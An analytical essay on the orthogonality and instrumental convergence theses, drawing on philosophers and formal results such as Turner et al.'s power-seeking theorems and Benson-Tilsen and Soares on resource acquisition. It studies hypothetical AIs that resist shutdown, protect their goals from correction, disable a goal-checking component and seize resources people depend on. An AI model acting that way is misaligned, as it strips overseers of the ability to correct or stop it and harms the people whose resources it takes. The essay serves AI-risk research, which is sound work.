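Some philosophers doubt that an agent could have even a mildly alien goal. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Yao (2019) explains in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* that we would understand him if he wanted the mud for a purpose we could see the good of. If he sees nothing good about having it, Anscombe thinks we cannot make sense of him as wanting it. The same goes for a man who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them on the roof for no particular reason.

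The man cannot meet Anscombe's demand just by saying that mud is good in itself. In a passage quoted in Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable*, she allows that an agent may be wrong to think a thing good, but insists that the good he has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good". On this view, as Yao notes, even a genocidal Nazi officer has intelligible desires, because we can see how a human being might mistakenly think genocide good. A man who wanted a twig only to lean it against his house, and wanted to do that for its own sake, would still baffle us, and so would a paperclip maximiser, which does not want paperclips for holding paper together.

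James Lenman and Sergio Tenenbaum think the man who says he wants a saucer of mud sounds odd partly because his sentence is incomplete. A saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, so he should say what he wants to happen. Yao replies that we would understand him no better if he said he wanted to eat it. A machine's utility function over outcomes would specify exactly what the machine wants, but Yao's puzzle would remain.

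In 1993, Warren Quinn gave an example that is closer to a machine. He imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though not to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thought that this state might help explain why he turned on a particular radio, but would give him no reason to do so. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree, and conclude that the man in the example does not desire to turn on radios. In their view, desires give people reasons only because they are dispositions to feel attracted to things, and he feels no attraction to turning on radios. Philosophers who define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to motivate action say that he does have this desire.

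It makes little difference who is right when predicting what he will do. Smithies and Weiss stipulate that his actions are intentional. He will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes that someone has rigged them with explosives. He chooses sensible means to an end that nobody can see the point of. Smithies and Weiss also accept that a creature with no feelings of attraction or aversion could have states that motivate it just as ours motivate us. If such a machine were built to turn on radios, electricity and door keys would be as useful to it as to a human radio enthusiast.

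Anscombe and Quinn have therefore found a limit on what people can understand as a desire or a reason, not on what a system can steer towards. Yao thinks that humans can desire things that do not seem good to them, but only if they find those things naturally attractive, and calls everything else "adesirable". That limit comes from human nature, so it does not restrict machines.

Yao also connects intelligibility with how people treat each other. We resent or admire people whose desires we understand, but we are more inclined to manage, treat, study or keep our distance from people whose desires make no sense to us. Those seem sensible ways to respond to a paperclip maximiser too. *The Guise of the Good*, a survey of the doctrine that people desire only what seems good to them in some way, describes how the doctrine can help us interpret strange behaviour. I can relate to you, however odd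 your behaviour looks, if I suppose that you see something good in it, but that supposition may be false of a machine.

### How people work out what an agent wants

Nobody observes a goal directly. If a woman takes an umbrella to the beach, she may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect sun and want shade. Her beliefs and desires explain her behaviour only in combination, so we cannot work out what she wants without assuming something about what she believes.

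Davidson described a similar problem with language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language. If the speaker says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining nearby, the interpreter can conclude that the words mean it is raining, but only by assuming that the speaker is usually right about the weather. This assumption is an application of Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that we should interpret other people, as far as is plausible, as consistent and mostly right by our own standards.

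In a paper also called *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man named Karl could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. One of his principles is that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, his version of charity, is that Karl should believe and desire roughly what we would in his place, allowing for the differences between his life and ours. An interpreter could still use the principle about good reasons on a machine with an alien goal, but using charity would mean asking what we would want in the machine's place, which is the mistake Bostrom warns against.

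In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett describes the "intentional stance": treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People can predict a chess computer's moves this way without knowing anything about its circuits. If the strategy reliably works on a system, Dennett thinks the system really has beliefs and desires. So a machine with a very strange internal design could still have goals, even if an engineer found no beliefs or desires inside it. But the strategy isn't always needed. One of Bostrom's examples of anthropomorphism is a person who complains that a vending machine is thinking for too long about her hot chocolate. She could predict its behaviour just as well by treating it as a simple mechanism.

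To apply the intentional stance, we have to start by attributing some desires. For people, Dennett suggests survival, the absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Mentioning any of these normally ends the "why?" questions. The man with the mud could not end them this way. For a chess computer, we can ask the designers. If a machine has acquired an alien goal that its designers did not intend, neither source helps, and we have to infer the goal from what the machine does, assuming that it acts sensibly.

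### One set of choices, two opposite goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined what an observer can infer without that assumption. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to learn what people want by watching what they do. Such programs usually assume that people choose the best option, perhaps with some random error, but people's mistakes are often systematic. They therefore divided an agent into two parts. A reward function scores each action in each situation, much as a utility function scores outcomes. A "planner" turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill and biases.

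More observation removes some kinds of uncertainty about goals. If a program has only ever run through mazes towards yellow cheese, its goal might be cheese or yellow things, and a maze containing white cheese and a yellow ball would help show which. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such cases by assuming that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. They prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is very short, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

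Their result means that opposite goals can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a machine makes the three choices below. On the rational reading, its utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and it takes the option with the highest expected utility. On the anti-rational reading, its utility is minus the number of paperclips, so it wants as few as possible, but it always takes the option with the lowest expected utility. The first figure in each pair is for the option the machine takes.

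| Choice | What the machine does | Rational reading: more paperclips are better | Anti-rational reading: fewer are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 5 paperclips, or none | Makes 5 | 5 against 0 | −5 against 0 |
| Make 8 for certain, or take an even chance of 20 or none | Takes the chance | 10 against 8 | −10 against −8 |
| Stay on and make 1,000, or let someone unplug it after 10 | Stays on | 1,000 against 10 | −1,000 against −10 |

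Both readings fit every choice the agent has made or could make. Reversing the sign of every utility reverses the ranking of the options, and choosing the worst option instead of the best cancels this out. Armstrong and Mindermann write p for a planner and R for a reward function, and define the opposite planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that −p(−R) = p(R), so an agent with the opposite goal and the opposite way of planning does exactly what the original agent does.

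Other readings also fit. The machine may value nothing and merely follow a fixed rule, or it may value each act for its own sake, like a radio man with a separate disposition for every occasion.

Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reliably identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. By this measure, the anti-rational reading is about as simple as the rational one, because it adds little more than two minus signs. The reading in which the agent values nothing is among the simplest possible, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that makes any chosen explanation very short.

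Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an accurate account of a person would be much longer. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separated what people want from their mistakes would have to include the size of every such bias. This part of the argument is informal, and they offer it as a conjecture. If they are right, preferring simpler accounts would lead an observer away from the accurate one.

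Yet people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People cannot have got these from observation alone. Lewis's principles and Dennett's list of basic desires are attempts to state some of these assumptions.

### Rationality as an assumption

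The difference between the anti-rational reading and the ordinary one would matter to an engineer who wanted to improve the machine's planning, because on the anti-rational reading, a machine that planned properly would stop making paperclips. It would not matter to someone trying to unplug the machine, which tries to stay on either way. The anti-rational reading can still look like a mere change of signs. Lewis's principle about good reasons rules it out, and Dennett would probably deny that the two readings describe different agents.

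Less extreme cases are harder to dismiss. Suppose a machine makes exactly 1,000 paperclips each day and then stops. It may want 1,000 a day and no more, or it may want as many as possible but have a fault in its planning. If engineers made it more intelligent without changing its goal, a machine that wanted only 1,000 would still stop there, while one that wanted more might look for more steel. When a baker stops work at noon, we can guess from what we know about people that she has sold enough or is tired. We know much less about what a paperclip machine might want, and we would have no idea what to expect from a goal that we could not express.

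Bostrom's argument requires the machine to have a goal and to be good at serving it, even if we can't identify that goal. Much of our evidence for this comes from interpreting the machine's behaviour. For a chess computer, the evidence is excellent. We assume that it has the goal of winning and plays well, we predict that it will beat most people, and it does. This is a good test because we had the idea of winning at chess before we saw any of the computer's moves. If we could choose any goal after seeing the moves, however complicated, we could make every possible sequence look perfectly rational, and the assumption of rationality would predict nothing.

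We therefore have to insist that goals be fairly simple in our own terms. But we have little right to insist on this with an alien machine, since its goal may be simple only in terms we lack. So the more alien a system is, the less secure the assumption that it is instrumentally rational. We can test this assumption for a paperclip maximiser much as we would for a chess computer. If a system had an inexpressible goal, we might watch it lay cables and build power stations without being able to tell how well it was serving that goal. And if a system had no recognisable beliefs or desires, we might not know what it would mean for the assumption to be true.

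Besides observing a machine's behaviour, engineers know how they trained it and can examine its inner workings, though they would still need some assumptions to decide which of those workings amounted to a goal. Machines that learn from human writing may also be less alien than Bostrom's examples, but that has to be checked in actual systems. If a machine had repeatedly seized power stations, people would be right to fear it whatever its goal was. But they would be predicting from its record, and Bostrom wanted a way to predict what a machine would do before it had a record.

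## Would a highly intelligent agent keep an alien goal?

A machine's goal gives it reasons to act, and we can predict its actions from those reasons only while it keeps the goal. A paperclip maximiser that stopped pursuing paperclips would no longer have a reason to acquire steel. Bostrom's argument therefore needs an agent that is excellent at finding means to a strange goal and never gives that goal up. Some philosophers doubt that a sufficiently intelligent agent would keep such a goal, because they think it would see that the goal was worthless. Others set that question aside and deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

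### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on Monday he will choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational, however well the man planned around it. If great intelligence rules out such an attitude, it may also rule out a final goal of making paperclips.

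Bostrom replies that Parfit's man, who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, may be intelligent but irrational. He could be skilled at planning and finding means, which is what Bostrom calls intelligence, and still fail to respond to some reasons that Parfit thinks he has. Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, calls this a "dubious definitional game". He suspects that if Parfit's example works, it works because someone with great skill at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to his future Tuesdays. In that case, the skills that Bostrom counts as intelligence would rule out some goals.

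But planning seems unlikely to cure the man of his indifference. On Monday he can predict that he will want to cancel the operation on Tuesday. Since he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, the prediction only gives him a reason to make cancelling impossible. On Tuesday he wishes he had cared the day before, but by then it is too late, and he is already indifferent to the next Tuesday. His own concerns never give him a reason to become more like us. He would need something else, such as a wish to be consistent or a sensitivity to reasons that do not depend on what he wants. A paperclip maximiser would not even have this conflict between days, because it would value paperclips equally on all of them.

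Danaher is right, though, that a definition cannot settle what is possible. Bostrom can define intelligence to exclude sensitivity to other reasons, but that does not show that anyone could build a system that is intelligent and lacks that sensitivity. Danaher thinks nobody will know whether a superintelligent machine could have Parfit's odd indifference until somebody builds one.

### Two kinds of intelligence

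Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a related worry in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would need general intelligence, like the human kind but greater, to escape our control. The second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

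Müller and Cannon argue that instrumental intelligence would not be enough for a machine to escape control. Programs already play Go far better than any person and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when it looks beyond the game and considers its power supply and its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine can widen its view like the general, they argue, it should also be able to ask whether winning at chess matters.

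Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they seem to assume that it will never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

However, there is a principled place to draw the line, between what affects the program's chances of winning and whether winning matters. A search for means could turn up "A power cut would stop me from winning", but however wide it became, it would not turn up "Winning is unimportant", because that has no effect on the program's chances. The general who retreats is still trying to win the war. If she starts to doubt that the war is worth winning, she presumably cares about something else as well, such as the lives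 of her soldiers. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. A machine with several final goals might face such conflicts constantly, but a machine with only one never would.

### From reflecting on a goal to changing it

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a generally intelligent agent might keep an alien goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They find all four implausible because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Human behavior is good evidence that general intelligence allows an agent to revise its goals, but much weaker evidence that it would make every agent do so. Müller and Cannon would need the stronger claim to show that a superintelligence could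 not keep an alien goal.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) goes through the same four options. He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any kind of thinking that we can. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goal it ended up with, because a machine's goal is what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, since that may depend on its design.

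He disagrees about whether a highly intelligent agent would revise its goal. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would still judge "better" by the number of paperclips, because it has not changed its goal yet. If it expects a million paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it will keep its goal.

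The same standard can also favour switching goals. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip in reach unless it rewrites its goal. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips. Causal and evidential decision theory both favour switching. Häggström notes that functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial rival, might recommend refusing, since its designers partly wanted agents that could protect themselves against blackmail.

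The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could not move beyond its narrow standard and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer keeps final goals stable but makes them harder to identify, since a true maximiser and a machine waiting for a worthier goal could both make paperclips in the same way for years. Häggström also admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind.

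He deals with the Go program by distinguishing two senses of an "accessible" thought, one that the program can consider and one that it would accept. The program can consider any thought that we can, including the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. Whether it would accept that thought depends on whether the thought is true, since greater intelligence should make an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means games of Go won, killing everyone has no negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, so the program would be right to reject the claim. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the program might well accept the claim but would have no reason to care.

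Häggström thinks people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want, not because they are more intelligent than a paperclip maximiser. His closest human example of the maximiser's dedication is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The example may also support him in another way, because many addicts reflect on their craving, judge it worthless and wish they were rid of it, yet still buy the heroin. But they can wish this only because they also care about other things, whereas a pure paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips.

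### Knowing what is right without caring about it

An agent that can reflect on its goal therefore won't necessarily change it. The agent must either already care about something that counts against the goal, or learn a truth that is enough by itself to motivate the change. Häggström takes the second possibility seriously. He uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for three claims taken together: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent who knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true, but grants that most of his reply would fail if they were.

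A strong form of moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. If this and moral realism are both true, and a superintelligence would know the moral truths, it seems to follow that it would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung argues, however, that philosophers who accept the third claim may not mean it in the sense the argument needs.

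Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give excellent advice but feel no inclination to act on any of it. Internalists can accept that she could exist while denying that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. Perhaps she uses "ought" only to report what other people call right. Similarly, a machine could say that killing is wrong while turning people into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement.

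According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. Railton drew partly on research into cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a highly intelligent system's moral responsiveness without damaging its other abilities. He does not claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, so the orthogonality thesis could still be true, but such a system would be much less likely if intelligent systems nearly always turned out moral.

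Dung objects that an excellent understanding of morality gives a machine no motive to follow it. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to replace that goal with a moral one. That seems right for a machine whose goal is already fixed. But Railton's suggestion is about how a system acquires its abilities. If responding to morally relevant features includes being moved by them, learning to respond to them could shape the machine's goal before it had a fixed goal to protect.

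Dung gives a better answer, based on how engineers train machines. In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward function and train the system to score highly on it. They can do this with almost any reward function, including pointless ones. Some programs have learned to move endlessly in circles in a video game, collecting rewards without playing the game as intended. Dung allows that this may not extend to a superintelligence, because the ability to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks might come only from some reward functions. He also allows that intelligence and final goals could be independent in machines but not in people.

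### Armstrong's defence of orthogonality

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to avoid metaethics by asking which machines could exist. He defends a restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex to handle and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He begins with AIXI, an idealised program that would pursue any reward signal extremely well but that no real computer could run. Suppose a program like this were asked to design a practical machine to serve some goal. Anyone who denies that such a machine could exist has to say that even this designer would fail. They also have to say that no human society, however rich and determined, could achieve the goal efficiently, since Armstrong counts a society as an intelligent system too.

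People might make paperclips efficiently only because someone was threatening them, in which case their final goal would be to stay alive. Armstrong suggests building such a threat into the machine. A simple component would check whether the machine was making paperclips and erase the more intelligent part if it was not. The whole machine would behave as if it wanted paperclips for their own sake. But the intelligent part would have a strong reason to disable the component, so this design seems less secure than one with a single goal.

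Another of his designs is more persuasive. An "oracle", in his sense, is a superintelligent program that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone attached it to a less intelligent machine whose goal was to make paperclips, the machine could ask which of its options would produce the most paperclips and take it. The combined system would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. To rule this out, a critic would have to explain why nobody could build an oracle, or why an oracle would refuse to answer a machine with that goal.

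Müller and Cannon could reply that the less intelligent machine would still reflect on its goal if it were as intelligent as a person. But people reflect on their goals too, and Armstrong stresses how different those goals remain. Charles Darwin was a humanitarian, while Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist, ran Japan's biological weapons programme during the Second World War. These examples show that human intelligence does not guarantee decent goals, though they are weaker evidence about minds far more intelligent than any person's.

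Armstrong also doubts that all superintelligent machines would converge on a few goals. Designers who expected a machine to abandon the goal they gave it would try hard to prevent this, and convergence would require nearly all of them to fail. He does not claim to have proved orthogonality for machines people could actually build, but he defends the weaker claim that we can infer extremely little about such a machine's final goal from its high intelligence.

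Even that weaker claim means that people cannot assume a capable machine will be kind, so the danger remains. If the claim were false and intelligence did lead machines to moral goals, people would have to predict the machines' behaviour from ethics, and the prediction might not be reassuring. Müller and Cannon discuss the possibility that the correct morality would favour human extinction, as does Häggström, who cites a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. In that case only pleasure matters morally, and a moral machine replaces human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently. A machine could also do a great deal of damage before it began to reflect.

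### Why keep a goal?

None of this shows that a machine with an alien goal would try to keep it, but Bostrom argues that it would. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them, because its future self will then work towards them. The agent therefore has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals. Häggström's maximiser reasons this way when it compares a million paperclips with a thousand.

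Bostrom allows four kinds of exception. As discussed above, an agent may adopt the goal of keeping its commitments, or delete part of a goal to save storage. It may also change its goals to please or frustrate other agents who care what its goals are. The kidnapper's ultimatum is an extreme case. Fourth, an agent may have a final goal about its own goals. For example, someone who wants to become compassionate has to acquire new concerns to get what she wants. In all four cases, the agent changes its goals because of what it already wants.

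### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish instrumental rationality, or means-rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has, because once the agent has dropped the goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to pursue that goal.

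A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She paints all day but does not press the button, and on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. According to the timing argument, she was never instrumentally irrational, because she worked towards her goal for as long as she had it.

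The critic answers that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she knew there would not be one unless she pressed it. Southan, Ward and Semler call a version of this the "delay objection". They reply that abandoning her goal cannot make her fail to achieve it while she still has it, since the failure comes later, when she no longer has the goal.

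The critic seems to have the stronger argument, because failing to achieve a goal is different from failing to take the means to it. Suppose a man wants to attend a wedding on an island tomorrow and deliberately misses the last ferry, which leaves today. He has already failed to take the means, although the wedding has not begun. This is true even if he will have forgotten about the wedding by morning.

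The timing argument is still partly right. On the wide-scope reading of the instrumental norm, an agent can comply by giving up its goal. Marian breaks no rule of means-end reasoning if she stops wanting a blue wall at the moment she decides not to press the button. But if she keeps wanting one until the evening, then for several hours she has a goal and doesn't intend to take a means she knows is necessary for it. The norm therefore lets an agent drop a goal immediately, but not keep it for now while knowingly letting it lapse later.

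It does not follow that a machine would drop its goal outright. Rewriting one's own goal is an act, and a machine that chooses acts by their effect on its present goal will usually find that this act scores badly. Others in the LessWrong discussion make the point with a simple model. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for 100 days. On the first day it can make 10 and keep its goal, or make 10 and switch to wanting cakes. What it does depends on how it evaluates the future:

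- If it counts only today's paperclips, both options score 10 and it has no reason to prefer either.
- If it counts paperclips over its whole life, keeping the goal scores 1,000 and switching scores 10, so it keeps the goal.
- If it scores each day by whatever goal it has on that day, it would like to switch to some goal so easy that it could hardly fail.

The machines that worry Bostrom evaluate the future in the second way. Southan replied in the discussion that the argument does not depend on any particular utility function and does not predict what agents will do. Southan also accepted that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and maintained only that abandoning the goal is not irrational. This concedes most of what Bostrom needs, because he predicts that many intelligent agents are likely to preserve their goals, which could be true even if it would not be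 irrational to abandon them. Gallow, who doubts much of the convergence thesis, also finds some bias towards keeping one's desires.

Southan and the commenters also disagree about what it is to have a goal. One commenter expects dangerous machines to care about their goals as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would presumably have resisted any change that made him willing to kill. Southan replies that an agent who believes murder is wrong may have a reason to resist such a change, but that an argument about every possible superintelligence cannot assume that it has moral beliefs. People may also lose well-being when they abandon a goal, and a machine may have no well-being to lose. So even if the same instrumental norm applies to both, a person may have reasons for keeping a goal that do not apply to a machine. Another commenter objects that an agent that doesn't care whether it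 reaches its goal hardly has a goal at all. That seems a fair point about how people use the word, but it doesn't settle which kind of machine engineers will build.

If the timing argument did succeed, it would remove one of Bostrom's five convergent means and leave the others largely in place. A machine that wants paperclips now still has a reason now to stay switched on and gather steel. But it might have no reason to stop engineers from correcting its goal, which would make it considerably less dangerous. If engineers didn't correct the goal, it might drift, and people could be less confident about what the machine would want in a year. How much that uncertainty matters depends on how many goals require the same means. For example, a machine whose goal drifted from paperclips to cakes would need flour instead of steel, but it would still need electricity.

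## Do most possible goals call for the same means?

Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of goals, including many that nobody has thought of. We can't test it just by finding two goals that share a means, such as making paperclips and making cakes, which both take electricity. We need some way of counting possible goals, and the answer depends heavily on how we count.

### Two doors

Suppose a machine has to choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A. The second leads to a room where the machine can choose among outcomes B, C and D. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the values it gives the four outcomes independently from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies behind the second door with probability 3/4. If A is the machine being off, and B, C and D are things it could do while running, this looks like a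 simple mathematical argument that most goals call for staying on.

But we could describe A more finely. Perhaps the machine can choose to face north, east or west when it shuts down. If we draw a separate value for each direction, there are three outcomes behind each door, and the probability that the second door is best falls to 1/2. If we distinguish all 360 degrees of the compass, the second door is best for fewer than 1% of goals.

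The only change is our assumption that the machine may care as much about which way it faces when off as about anything it could do while running. If it doesn't care about the direction, the 360 outcomes have the same value and count as one, which takes us back to 3/4. So a claim about "most goals" means little until we say which differences between outcomes a goal is likely to depend on. Most people would ignore which way a switched-off machine faces, but they would be relying on their own sense of what matters.

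The extra outcomes behind the second door help the machine only if it can pick the one it likes best. Suppose instead that the door led to B, C or D at random, with equal chances. The machine would then compare the value of A with the average of the other three values. If we draw the values from a symmetric distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the machine has a 1/2 probability of preferring the second door.

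### Moving rewards between states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of the two-door result. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices over time. The model has a finite set of states. At each step, the agent takes an action, and its current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent collects the reward of each state it visits. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now is worth γ². A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

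The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, V\* is the total reward an optimal policy would earn starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

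For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is stuck forever in a state with a reward of 0.6. Its total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Subtracting the first 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6. So the power of a state with no way out is the average of the rewards it might have. If we draw every reward uniformly between 0 and 1, that average is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the first state's power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With 99 states to choose from, including the current one, it is 0.99.

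These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. Turner and colleagues therefore base their claims about "most reward functions" on every way of rearranging a function's rewards among the states. One option is better for "most" reward functions if, whichever function we start from, at least as many rearrangements make it better than the alternative as make it worse. Suppose the rewards for A, B, C and D are 9, 5, 2 and 0 in some order, and the machine cares only about its average reward in the long run. Six of the 24 arrangements put the 9 on A, and the other 18 put it on B, C or D, so the second door is best in 18 cases. The same is true of any four different numbers.

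The proof pairs each arrangement of rewards that favours the first door with one that favours the second. Whenever A has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of A and B gives B the highest. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so at least as many favour the second door as the first. The same method works whenever the possible futures behind one action include a copy of those behind another, once we relabel the states.

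The model usually represents shutdown as a terminal state, which leads only back to itself. An agent that avoids shutdown can normally reach several other states and stay in whichever it prefers. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown. The paper's example is a moment in the video game Pac-Man when going left means immediate death and the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Staying alive is better under most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

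The basic theorem guarantees only "at least half". In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raise this to at least three-quarters for one of the original paper's small examples, the same figure as for the two doors. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

The Pac-Man result is narrower than it sounds. Turner and colleagues treat death as a "game over" state that shows the final positions on the board. Dying later in another corner of the maze presumably leads to a different final state, so some of the outcomes that make it attractive to stay alive are other ways to die. The result therefore gives the player a reason to avoid this particular death now. The theorem also applies to any other single state in which an agent could remain. For example, most reward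 functions would not make it best for a robot to idle forever in the centre of a room. Shutdown is not optimal for most reward functions because it is one state among many and the agent cannot leave it.

Having more power is not always better. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3. From the northern state, an agent can reach every long-run outcome worth choosing from the north-eastern one, and at least one more. But when they draw rewards at random, going north-east is optimal two-thirds of the time. An agent that can get what it wants directly by going north-east has no reason to go north first.

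The paper's theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, while policies that machines learn in practice are rarely optimal. The paper conjectures but does not prove that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Its method also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although a designer is more likely to specify some than others.

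### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

Acquiring resources is the means that worries people most, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a pool of resources. At each step, the agent allocates resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its options in a region depend on the resources it has put there, and its actions can consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

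A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that may need resources at first but eventually returns them and produces something new. For example, building solar panels takes energy, which the panels later replace. Suppose an agent does not care what happens in some region, and a cheap lunch there would yield resources that let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from that region. This is still true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there. If the region's resources raise the value it can achieve elsewhere from 100 to 130, the agent will take them as long as the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth less than 30 to it.

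Their example is a universe made of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose it cares about a region that reads 0000 and not about a neighbouring region that reads 0101. Using only the first region, it could burn two bits and flip the other two to get two 1s. If it burns all four bits in the neighbouring region instead, it has enough energy to flip all four bits in the first region and get four 1s.

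If the agent cares equally about both regions, it will burn three of the six 0s and flip the other three, for a total of five 1s. The neighbouring region no longer reads 0101 whether the agent is indifferent to it or has its own plans for it, so any people who lived there and liked it as it was would be worse off.

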